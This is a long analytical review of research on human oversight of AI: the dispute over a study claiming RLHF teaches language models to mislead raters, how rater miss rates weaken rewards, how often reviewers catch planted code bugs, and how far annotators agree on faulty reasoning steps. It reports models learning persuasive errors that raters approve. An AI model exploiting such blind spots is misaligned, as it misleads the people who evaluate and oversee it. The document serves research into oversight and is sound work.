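Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard RLHF pipeline in a 2025 paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) disputed that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which appeared in the conference's blog track. When they tried to build on the published code, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The released initial model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

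Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing information in the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument from the model being trained, but not the story, so it could not tell a true argument from a merely plausible one. The model being trained did receive the story, but the code cut its input to a few hundred tokens. They had GPT-4o check whether the shortened text was enough to answer the question, and it judged the text insufficient in about 86–88% of cases.

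A model trained this way usually can't work out the right answer, and the reward model can't penalise it for being wrong, so training can improve nearly nothing except how persuasively it writes. Chandna and colleagues consider these major bugs, which a developer would normally try to remove. They argue that the bugs made the experiment resemble earlier studies in which researchers deliberately induced misleading behaviour.

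They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. This time they gave both the model and the reward model the full story, used a newer model that could handle long texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In an additional run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they had expected, but the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. This run doesn't support that conclusion, because changing the model or prompts was evidently enough to remove the pattern. The run also suggests that the original result was fragile.

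Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their rerun also leaves open what human raters would have done. Raters can miss more errors even if accuracy stays flat, as long as the arguments become more persuasive. The rerun covered only one of the three settings. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, more than their academic budget could easily support.

Chandna and colleagues criticized the programming experiment more mildly. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not run a corrected version, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

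### The reply

Wen and colleagues maintain that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They told Chandna and colleagues that limited information is realistic, because people judging under time pressure cannot check every answer against a long article. They also said that the human judges in an earlier debate experiment had not seen the full story either. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid them. They never prompted or trained the model to deceive, and they consider the reward model different enough from a human rater that fooling the humans was still unintended.

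The comparison with earlier judges is loose because those judges had help that the reward model lacked, including a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from the story. The raters in the human evaluation also had the whole passage. Three minutes gave them only limited access to the text, but they could look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do.

Chandna and colleagues also write that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it. A reader could hardly have learned from the table what each model saw.

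### What survives the challenge

The dispute over the reward model's inputs does not change the measured miss rates, because the raters judged real outputs with known gold labels. The share of wrong outputs they approved before RLHF, 41–47% for reading and about 30% for programming, does not depend on the disputed training. Those figures come from screened, paid raters judging a small model not yet optimised for approval.

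The figures after training are also valid, but they measure something narrower: how often people approve wrong answers from a model trained against a judge that couldn't check its claims. The same situation can arise outside the laboratory. A developer might collect approvals on legal summaries or scientific answers from raters who never open the sources, and a reward model trained on those approvals would have much the same inability to check claims.

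The challenge weakens the causal claim. The model usually could not find the right answer, so the experiment cannot show that RLHF favours persuasion when honest improvement is also possible. The rerun suggests that a model with the full text will improve its answers, at least when the reward model also has the text. A rise of 24 points is therefore a poor forecast for a typical RLHF pipeline. However, the rerun does not show that the rise would be zero, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing.

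The programming experiment is better evidence that training has an effect, because the model could see most of the problems in full and the reward was informative, though incomplete. But it used ten raters and a reward that copied their habits, so it is more reliable as evidence of a possible mechanism than of the effect's typical size. Chandna and colleagues do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

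### How approving wrong answers weakens the reward

Suppose an answer earns 1 point when a rater approves it and 0 otherwise, and raters approve 80% of right answers. A right answer then earns 0.80 points on average, and a wrong answer earns the miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. The model's incentive to be right is the difference between the two.

| Miss rate | Average reward, right answer | Average reward, wrong answer | Gain from being right |
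|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 41.0% | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 65.1% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The second and third rows use the miss rates from the task-specific reading experiment. Moving from the second row to the third removes more than 60% of the gain from answering correctly, even though raters treat right answers the same in both. At a miss rate of 80%, the model gains nothing by being right, and above 80% it gets more reward for wrong answers.

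In general the gain is J = 1 − m − f, where m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call it Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what it does in a common training method that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²

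where η sets the size of each training step and σ is the spread of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so J alone decides the direction. When it is positive, wrong answers die out. At zero the model drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. Tests on a Python programming task with artificial reward errors showed the same reversal as J passed through zero.

By this formula, the drop from 0.39 to 0.15 slows learning to about 42% of its earlier speed when half the answers are wrong. The final result does not change, because any positive J eventually leads to right answers in Rad and colleagues' model.

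The raters' actual verdicts provide another estimate of the gap. When half of all answers are right, J equals 1 minus twice the overall error rate. Answers on the reading task were right about half the time, so J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward and from about 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward. These are rough figures from small samples, and "unsure" verdicts on right answers pull them down. Nobody trained a model on these verdicts, but using them as the next round's reward would have taught the model almost nothing in the first case and probably the wrong thing in the second.

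A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a method that subtracts the miss rate from each reward and divides the result by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the reward becomes 1.29 for an approval and −0.14 for a rejection, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. In tests with these rates, models trained on corrected rewards performed nearly as well as those trained on error-free ones. If the miss rate is 65.1% and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the two values become 2.34 and −4.37. The averages are still correct, but each mistaken verdict gives a reward much further from the correct value.

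Both the formula and the correction treat the miss rate as the same for every wrong answer, but raters miss persuasive errors more often. In a hypothetical set of 80 answers, 40 are right, 30 are crudely wrong and 10 are persuasively wrong. Raters approve 80% of the right answers, 10% of the crude errors and 90% of the persuasive ones. Their overall miss rate is 30%, and J is 0.5, which seems acceptable. Yet raters approve the persuasive errors most often, so training makes those errors more common. At first the right answers also become more common, because both replace crude errors, and accuracy rises. Once the crude errors are gone, persuasive errors begin to replace right answers. A miss rate measured early in training would not have revealed this problem.

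### Later studies with human raters

No later study appears to have fixed the training problems and remeasured human miss rates on the same questions before and after RLHF. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which examines whether post-training leads models to invent references, still describes Wen and colleagues' result as the closest prior one. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a follow-up to the OpenAI experiments, lists human evaluation as future work.

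The nearest human evidence comes from *RLHS* (2025), in which people did a marketplace task with AI assistants trained either on immediate feedback or on feedback that took later consequences into account. Users were at first marginally more satisfied with the model trained on immediate feedback, but their satisfaction fell sharply once they learned the outcomes. Their initial ratings of that model did not correlate significantly with the real benefit they received (p = 0.47), but their initial ratings of the other model did (p = 0.0005).

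This fits the idea that a model trained on quick approval learns to get it. It doesn't give a miss rate, because users rated their satisfaction, not whether an answer was correct. Finding a significant correlation in one group but not the other also does not prove that the groups differ.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, and misleading language became more common. On political questions, for example, vague qualifiers rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%. These increases measure what the model wrote, so they don't show how much of the misleading language a careful rater would have caught.

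## How many planted bugs do paid code reviewers find?

Wen and colleagues gave students ten minutes to judge each program and asked only how confident they were that the code was right. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to write full reviews of short, model-written programs. The contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program, but their reviews still left out most of the bugs that other contractors had planted.

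The researchers used these human reviews as a baseline for CriticGPT, an AI critic that reads an answer and writes a critique of it. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, with RLHF on contractors' ratings of critiques. The paper is mainly about the critic, so it covers the human reviewers' performance in less detail.

### How contractors planted the bugs

A contractor took a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, added a bug to the code, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. In the paper's example, a function returns a list of n empty lists. The original code makes n separate lists, while the edited code makes n references to a single list, so adding an item to one changes them all. The edited function runs without an error, and its output looks right until somebody modifies it.

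The contractor then ran an AI critic on the edited code and made the bug trickier if the critic found it. The critic had to miss the bug at least once in three attempts. Even if strictly enforced, this rule would mainly have removed bugs that the critic almost always finds. If the three attempts are independent and the critic finds a bug with probability q, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. That is 97% for a bug the critic finds 30% of the time, 78% at 60%, and 27% at 90%.

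McAleese and colleagues report that this filter made the bugs noticeably harder to spot, both for them and for the critics. It probably raised the human miss rate too, since many bugs that are obvious to a model are presumably obvious to people.

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. The programs were short. Answers in the critic's training data, which came from the same source, averaged 300 to 400 tokens. A reviewer with fifty minutes could read a program of that length many times, so lack of time is less likely to explain the misses here than in the experiments with deadlines.

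### What the reviewers caught

The paper shows the catch rates only in a bar chart, so the figures here are estimates read by eye and could each be off by a few percentage points. The contractors caught roughly 25% of the planted bugs and CriticGPT caught roughly 85%, so they missed about 75% and 15%, respectively. ChatGPT, which was prompted to write critiques but not trained for it, came in between.

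McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models, but they consider their contractors representative of the experienced people OpenAI used in production. The figure is therefore directly relevant to RLHF, but less relevant to what the best programmers can do.

The contractors' 75% miss rate and the students' 30% miss rate before RLHF measure different things. The students gave verdicts, so random guessing would have caught a good share of the wrong programs. The contractors had to mention the particular bug in a free-text review, which they could almost never do by guessing. Their score is therefore closer to a measure of localization than of detection. A reviewer would still be counted as missing the planted bug if they rejected the program for another reason, or noticed the bug but thought it too minor to mention.

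Scoring a review's text can also give fewer misses than scoring its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested recent Claude models on plausible but wrong patches (proposed changes to a program). In one setting, the smallest model accepted 28 wrong patches, but 16 of those reviews named the defect, so scoring the verdicts gives 28 misses and scoring the text gives 12. The paper suggests that a model may have noticed the behaviour and decided that the task didn't require different behaviour. Human reviewers could do the same, and their reviews would count as catches under McAleese and colleagues' scoring.

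### Who scored the reviews

Contractors from the same pool decided whether a review had caught the bug. They compared four critiques of one program side by side, using the original description of the bug, and weren't told who or what had written each critique. They rated each one on a seven-point scale from "definitely missed" to "definitely included", so the catch rate depends somewhat on which ratings the researchers counted as a catch.

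The scorers came from the same pool as the reviewers, but the harm is limited because a scorer only has to match a review against a description of the bug, which is much easier than finding the bug. Scorers also agreed more on whether a review matched than on any other question. Nobody scored their own reviews in the evaluation. In the training data, contractors typically rated their own bug descriptions more generously than other people did.

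The shared pool is a bigger concern for overall preferences. Scorers preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. But CriticGPT was trained on this pool's rankings to produce critiques its members like, so the high preference rate partly measures how well that training worked.

All the programs in the comparison contained a known bug, so the experiment could not measure how often reviewers raise false alarms on correct code. The researchers instead asked scorers whether each critique contained an invented problem or a trivial complaint. People produced far fewer of both than either model did. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call its rate quite high.

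This matters when comparing catch rates, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the planted bug. CriticGPT's search procedure makes the trade-off adjustable. It forces the model to begin each comment by quoting some code, samples several continuations, keeps the most promising ones and repeats the process, which yields 28 candidate critiques. It then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

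score + k × number of quoted passages

where the score comes from the reward model. Raising k selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more of them. At the setting behind the main results, a critique quotes four passages on average. The 85% therefore belongs to one chosen level of strictness, and the contractors' 25% to a stricter standard of what is worth reporting.

### Bugs that a rater had already caught

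Scorers called a review comprehensive if it left out no clear and severe problem. Human reviews met that standard more often on the natural bugs than on the planted ones.

CriticGPT's advantage also shrank on natural bugs, where scorers preferred its critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of about 58–67% (the paper prints narrower 69% intervals). This may be partly because CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs and had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. That training can't explain the whole gap between CriticGPT and the contractors on planted bugs, though, because ChatGPT, which hadn't had it, also caught many more of them than the contractors did.

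Planting bugs makes measurement more consistent. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of natural, low-rated code was better when they had no reference bug. They agreed significantly more when they had a description of a planted bug to check against.

### Why the reviewers missed so many

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human reviews and give three reasons for the gap between people and models, in order of importance:

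1. The reviews were short. Contractors working without AI help made fewer comments, despite the time they spent.
2. Some contractors lacked the necessary domain knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.
3. Some of the planted bugs were simply hard to spot.

The ranking is the researchers' judgement, and they did not test it by changing one factor at a time. If short reviews are the main cause, some of the misses come from habit. A reviewer who finds one serious fault may reasonably stop there, since the program needs fixing anyway, and a developer who only wants to know whether to reject the program loses nothing. But if the reviewer stops too early without finding a serious fault, the developer will probably approve a broken program. The catch rate doesn't separate these two situations.

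### Starting from an AI critique

In another condition, the researchers gave contractors a review form already filled in with the AI critic's comments. The contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often.

With the critic's help, people wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than they did unaided. These reviews were no more comprehensive than the critic's own, but they had fewer invented problems and nitpicks. Reviews by unaided people had the fewest. This suggests that the critic found most of the bugs and the person's main contribution was to remove false or trivial complaints, which would leave the team's miss rate close to the critic's.

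OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, leads with the claim that people with help from CriticGPT outperform those without it 60% of the time. That figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted review, not an increase in the number of bugs caught, and it would be 50% if the help made no difference. On the natural bugs it was 60.4%, with a 95% interval of about 56–65%.

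Better reviews don't necessarily lead to better verdicts. In the one experiment that tested verdicts directly, AI critiques gave no significant benefit. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution from two attempts at a difficult competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. They saw an AI critique of each but couldn't run the code. They were less accurate on harder problems.

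McAleese and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in computing power explains this result. They sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each of these hard problems, but sampled only one critique per solution, from an early critic without the search procedure. A stronger critic might have done better. Still, the result shows that the benefit on short everyday programs does not necessarily extend to bugs the critic can't find.

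### A second look at "flawless" answers

The researchers also checked answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. They ran a version of CriticGPT without the search procedure on a large subset of these answers. When it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

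It is tempting to conclude that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a second look at "flawless" answers without that filter. Suppose there are 1,000 such answers. The unaided second look marks down 60 of them. The assisted look marks down 24% of whatever the critic flags:

| Answers flagged per 1,000 | Marked down with a critique | Marked down on an unaided second look at all 1,000 |
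|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 60 |
| 250 | 60 | 60 |
| 500 | 120 | 60 |

The assisted method finds more problems overall only if the critic flags more than a quarter of the answers. It may still save labour, because people read fewer answers for each problem they find.

The flagged answers were also probably worse than average. Contractors who reread only those might have marked down more than 6% even without seeing a critique. A clean comparison would randomly assign reviewers to reread the same flagged answers with or without a critique.

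Neither check had verified labels. A convincing but false critique can lead a reviewer to mark down a sound answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems. The 6% may instead be too low, because the second contractor can overlook the same error as the first. If second contractors caught only half of the serious errors and raised no false alarms, 12% of the "flawless" answers would contain a serious error. The checks show that one person's "flawless" rating is unreliable, but they don't give a miss rate.

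### Professional developers on longer programs

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a controlled experiment outside OpenAI, found a lower miss rate on different material. The researchers planted 48 quality issues in twelve programs of 75 to 528 lines and had 29 developers, with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience, review them. In the median review done from scratch, the developer found 50% of the planted issues.

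Most of these issues, 78% in the Java programs and 64% in the Python programs, were things that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The rest were functional defects, like a routine that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. The researchers avoided bugs that made the program crash, because a developer would rarely submit such code for review. They found no significant difference in how often reviewers caught each type of issue, but the sample was small for that question.

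The unaided developers reported an average of 7.7 issues per review, including some that weren't planted, but still missed about half of the planted bugs. Short reviews are therefore unlikely to be the only reason code reviewers in general miss bugs, even if they were the main reason OpenAI's contractors did.

Each developer could review up to three programs, each from a different starting point: a blank review, a review by ChatGPT Plus (then running GPT-4), and a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted issue but presented as automatically generated.

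| Starting point | Planted issues already listed | Planted issues in final review (median) | Issues reported (mean) | Distinct lines commented on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | none | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| ChatGPT review | 42% on average | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

Developers given a ChatGPT review found 50% of the planted bugs, about the same share as developers working unaided. If they had kept everything useful in the review and found half of the remaining bugs, they would have found about 71%. They fell short because they tended to stay on the lines the review had already mentioned. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automatic review only after they have submitted their own.

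In the experiment reported in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), starting from an AI review had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on the odds of finding a planted issue. The 95% interval runs from about halving those odds to doubling them. The paper's summary, that an AI review is a counterproductive starting point, is therefore too strong for planted issues. However, the AI review did not add its own finds to those people would have made without it, and it saved no measurable time.

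The 50% and OpenAI's 25% can't show which group reviewed better, because the bugs, programs and reviewers all differed. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) also planted faults for 32 practitioners to review, but they tracked eye movements and did not measure how many faults the practitioners found.

### AI bug-finding since 2024

CriticGPT's 85% comes from an earlier generation of tools. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI designed CriticGPT for simpler tasks and that it wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's later reviewer can search a whole code repository and run the program. In tests with GPT-5, this access let the model catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, so the improvement didn't come only from stricter reviewing.

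OpenAI then chose to let the deployed reviewer miss somewhat more bugs to reduce false alarms, because it believed engineers stop using a noisy tool. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That figure reflects how useful the comments were and doesn't account for bugs the reviewer didn't comment on. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs it found using only issues that people had already confirmed, which probably makes the test easier in the same way as the set of natural bugs in the CriticGPT experiment.

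Newer tests with planted defects also include sound code, so they can show whether reviewers that catch more defects also wrongly reject more sound code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) compared several models as reviewers of AI-written scientific code. The models caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects, missing 2% to 34%, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound code.

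McAleese and colleagues blamed some human misses on missing domain knowledge, which limits models too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that violate a professional convention the code doesn't state. For example, one program scheduled aircraft maintenance only after a plane had exceeded its limits on both flight hours and flight cycles, when exceeding either should have been enough. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% across such functions. Rates were high where the code still contained a clue and low where the reviewers had to know the convention. Each experiment used only five functions, so the range is weak evidence of how often AI reviewers miss bugs for this reason in ordinary code.

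## How far do annotators agree on which step is wrong?

The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues could describe a bug in their own words, anywhere in the review. Process supervision requires more precision because annotators must label each step of a chain. When a model makes a natural error, nobody knows in advance which step is wrong, so developers often check the labels by having several people label the same chain and measuring how far they agree.

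### From a reasoning chain to a row of labels

An annotator usually reads the problem, then marks each step of the reasoning in order until the first incorrect one. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 math problems.

Stopping at the first step they mark wrong saves annotators time but makes the labels less reliable, because an annotator who wrongly objects to step 2 never judges the real error in step 6.

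Lightman and colleagues chose many solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model. Such solutions are more informative than obvious blunders, and probably harder to label. Because the final answer is wrong, an annotator who marks every step as correct has almost certainly missed an error. The main text doesn't report how often that happened.

In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), annotators correct wrong steps instead of stopping at them. The model answers questions by calling tools such as a search engine or a calculator. At each turn, the annotator marks the model's thought, its choice of tool, and the input it gives the tool. If any part is wrong, the annotator rewrites it and the model continues from the corrected version, so later steps don't build on an error the annotator has noticed. But after the first correction, two annotators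 may be looking at different chains, which makes their labels hard to compare.

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, split the annotation of their dataset, REVEAL, into two tasks. Annotators judge whether each step follows from the earlier ones, assuming any factual claims are true, and separately judge whether Wikipedia passages support those claims. In their example, a reasoning chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more. An annotator judging the logic should accept the conclusion, even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

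### Agreement beyond chance

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when most steps are correct. Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 steps.

| | B marks correct | B marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks correct** | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| **A marks wrong** | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 steps. But if each had marked 14 steps as wrong at random, they would still have agreed on about 76, because most of their labels would have been "correct" anyway. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

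κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50

The same 88% agreement can give a different kappa. If the annotators had agreed that 44 of 100 steps were correct and 44 were wrong, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the table, the annotators disagree on 12% of steps. Two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ about 24% of the time, so alpha is also 0.50. Unlike kappa, which compares two annotators, alpha works with any number and allows for missing labels. For example, if five people label a step and split four to one, four of the ten pairs disagree. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

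Alpha can also treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement. When annotators give the number of the first wrong step, one version of alpha counts any two different answers as a full disagreement, while another counts steps 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than steps 4 and 9.

### The published figures

Agreement was high in two further datasets. BIG-Bench Mistake, the dataset behind *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, covers mechanical tasks such as alphabetizing words. The other dataset comes from *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) and contains labelled answers to college-level questions on US civil procedure.

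| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Labels per chain | Published agreement | Treatment of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (Lightman and colleagues) | Competition math | People admitted at 75% agreement with gold labels | Not stated in main text | None in main text | "Neutral" label for ambiguous steps |
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school math | Human annotators with reference solutions | One, or two for 20% of solutions | Measured, but no figure given in the account of data collection | Removed low-agreement annotators and ambiguous problems, about 20% of the data |
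| ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues) | Grade-school to Olympiad math | Doctoral-level experts | Three to five | First three unanimous on 66% of kept chains | Kept a chain only if three agreed |
| BIG-Bench Mistake | Sorting, object tracking, logic, arithmetic | No domain expertise | At least three | Alpha 0.98 to 1.00 | Majority label |
| REVEAL (Jacovi and colleagues) | General-knowledge questions | Pool of 13 English speakers | Five for each task | Alpha 0.49 for facts, 0.46 for logic | Set aside 18% of answers as undecided |
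| Mishra and colleagues | Legal questions | Students | Three, on ten chains | Average kappa 0.82 | Cross-checking to settle differences |
| ToolComp | Questions needing several tools | Human annotators | Not stated | None in main text | Authors and three trusted annotators re-reviewed everything |

There is little public evidence that the two best-known sets of labels for process supervision are consistent. The 75% entry requirement for PRM800K is only a minimum, and an annotator could meet it while disagreeing with one gold label in four.

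The ProcessBench figure is an average over flawed and error-free chains, not an agreement coefficient. On chains whose final label was "no error", the first three experts were unanimous 88% of the time. On flawed chains they were unanimous 54% of the time, falling from 67% on grade-school problems to 48% on the hardest set. Experts who find no error all give the same label, but those who find one in a nine-step chain can place it at any of nine steps, so they may name different steps even when they have all noticed that something is wrong.

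REVEAL's annotators agree on more steps than its low alphas suggest. In the part of the dataset that Jacovi and colleagues use for evaluation, about 85–88% of the logical steps are correct. With that mix, an alpha of 0.46 means that two annotators agree on roughly 86–88% of steps, much as in the worked table. But agreement on the wrong steps matters here, and it is lower. In the worked table, the two annotators together marked 20 steps as wrong but agreed on only eight of them.

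The legal figure of 0.82 is the average kappa for three pairs of annotators, at 0.86, 0.78 and 0.81. Mishra and colleagues call this almost perfect agreement, but it comes from only ten chains, or about 55 steps if the chains were of average length for the model that produced them. If the kappas measure agreement on whether a step contains an error, the 95% interval for one pair runs from roughly 0.65 to nearly 1. The chains came from the smallest and oldest model they tested, which they chose partly because it made more varied errors. They expected larger models to make fewer surface-level mistakes, so agreement on those models' errors could be lower.

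### Tasks that leave little room for dispute

Tyen and colleagues, who built BIG-Bench Mistake, chose tasks where they expected mistakes to be unambiguous. In their example, a model sorting four words leaves out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, which an annotator can notice without special knowledge. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.979 for sorting words, 0.984 for arithmetic, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects.

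The annotators considered more than whether the final answer was right. Of the 300 logical deduction chains, 45 had a right answer, but the annotators marked a mistake in 294, so they must have marked one in at least 39 of those 45.

General-knowledge questions require more judgement. Jacovi and colleagues examined the REVEAL steps on which annotators agreed least, allowing more than one cause of disagreement per step. On the 199 factual steps, annotators most often disagreed about how much world knowledge to apply (26%) and the boundary between labels (24%). For example, one annotator may accept a passage about a football club as sufficient support for a claim about the Spanish league, while another wants the passage to name the league. On the 52 logical steps, the most common causes were problems with calculations or units (42%), unclear references (31%), and an invalid inference in an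 earlier step (29%).

Agreement can also vary between types of step in the same dataset. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for documents before they answer, compares labels from two AI models. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for steps that only reasoned. The researchers attribute the last figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample, and two people may disagree for different reasons than two models do. But people probably also find "useful" harder to apply consistently than "correct".

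Shared reference material may also raise agreement. Mishra and colleagues told annotators to check their labels against explanations by legal experts, and even then the work took 30 to 60 minutes per chain. A shared explanation gives annotators a common guide to where a chain goes wrong, which makes their labels more consistent. But their agreement is then no longer good evidence of what they would have found without help.

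### Several places for the same error

Even careful annotators can locate the same flaw differently. In an invented example, a model solves an equation:

1. The equation is x(x − 3) = 4(x − 3).
2. Divide both sides by x − 3, which gives x = 4.
3. Check: 4 × 1 = 4 × 1.
4. The only solution is x = 4.

The number 3 is also a solution, but the model lost it when it divided by x − 3, which is zero if x is 3. One annotator marks step 2 because the division needed the condition that x is not 3. Another accepts the division as covering every other value of x and marks step 4, where the word "only" makes the claim false.

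Measured agreement between annotators depends on what researchers count. If one annotator places the first error in a four-step chain at step 2 and another places it at step 4, they agree that the chain is flawed but not on where the first error is. If researchers label every step from the first error onwards as incorrect, the annotators agree on steps 1 and 4 but not on steps 2 and 3, so their agreement is 50%. A published agreement coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it was calculated for whole chains, first errors or individual steps.

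Skipped steps cause a similar problem, because the missing reasoning has no line of its own. An annotator can mark the last step before the gap or the first one after it. Two annotators are also more likely to choose the same step if the argument has only three long paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks in their solutions so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. They found that the model also changed the content in under 0.5% of cases, and they removed solutions whose final answer had changed.

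### What the instructions count as an error

Some disagreements disappear once annotators use the same definition of a wrong step, but projects define it differently. The labelling criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025) require a good step to be easy to verify as well as correct. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses the proof-checking language Lean to label steps in mathematical arguments, marks the first step that lacks a justification.

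| Kind of step | Counts as an error | Doesn't count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| True, but not justified | *LeanPRM* | Zheng and colleagues, unless the gap affects the solution's validity |
| Valid, but leads to a dead end | Uesato and colleagues, if the model would have to undo it | Lightman and colleagues (neutral); *VersaPRM*, if the approach is logical |
| Irrelevant to the question | Mishra and colleagues | Jacovi and colleagues |
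| Correct, but laborious to verify | *VersaPRM* | Uesato and colleagues |

*LeanPRM* suggests that such a difference may have lowered its AI verifier's score on ProcessBench, because the verifier could be expected to object too early, at steps that were true but unjustified. At three successive points in training, it flagged a step before the human-labelled one 158, 236 and then 379 times. The rise fits this explanation, but the verifier may simply have become more prone to false alarms. The paper doesn't examine the early flags, and the training data also changed between the first two points.

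Formal checking can also produce doubtful labels. In one *LeanPRM* example, a step is mathematically sound, but its Lean version names a theorem in a form the software doesn't accept. The check fails, and the error is recorded as a misapplied theorem.

It is hard to set one rule for harmless slips, such as errors that cancel out later, because developers have different purposes. A developer who wants a model to state only true things should count these slips, while one who mainly wants to know whether an argument holds may prefer to ignore them. If the instructions don't specify a rule, some annotators will mark the slip and others will ignore it.

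A third label lets annotators mark a step as ambiguous, but it also changes the agreement figure. Lightman and colleagues allowed "neutral" labels so that they could decide later whether to treat ambiguous steps as positive or negative. If one annotator marks a step positive and another marks it neutral, they disagree on the original three-label scale. They also disagree if the researchers treat neutral as negative, but they agree if the researchers treat it as positive.

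### Annotators can agree and both be wrong

When two annotators overlook the same flaw, they count as agreeing, which raises their kappa. The arithmetic chains in BIG-Bench Mistake may contain such cases. Of 300 chains, 255 had a wrong final answer, but the annotators marked a mistake in only 238. At least 17 chains therefore had a wrong answer and no marked mistake, even though agreement was almost perfect (an alpha of 0.984). Some of these 17 may contain no error, because the researchers accepted only exact matches, and a difference in formatting would have made a right answer count as wrong. If all 17 contain real errors, annotators missed at least 7% of the flawed arithmetic chains.

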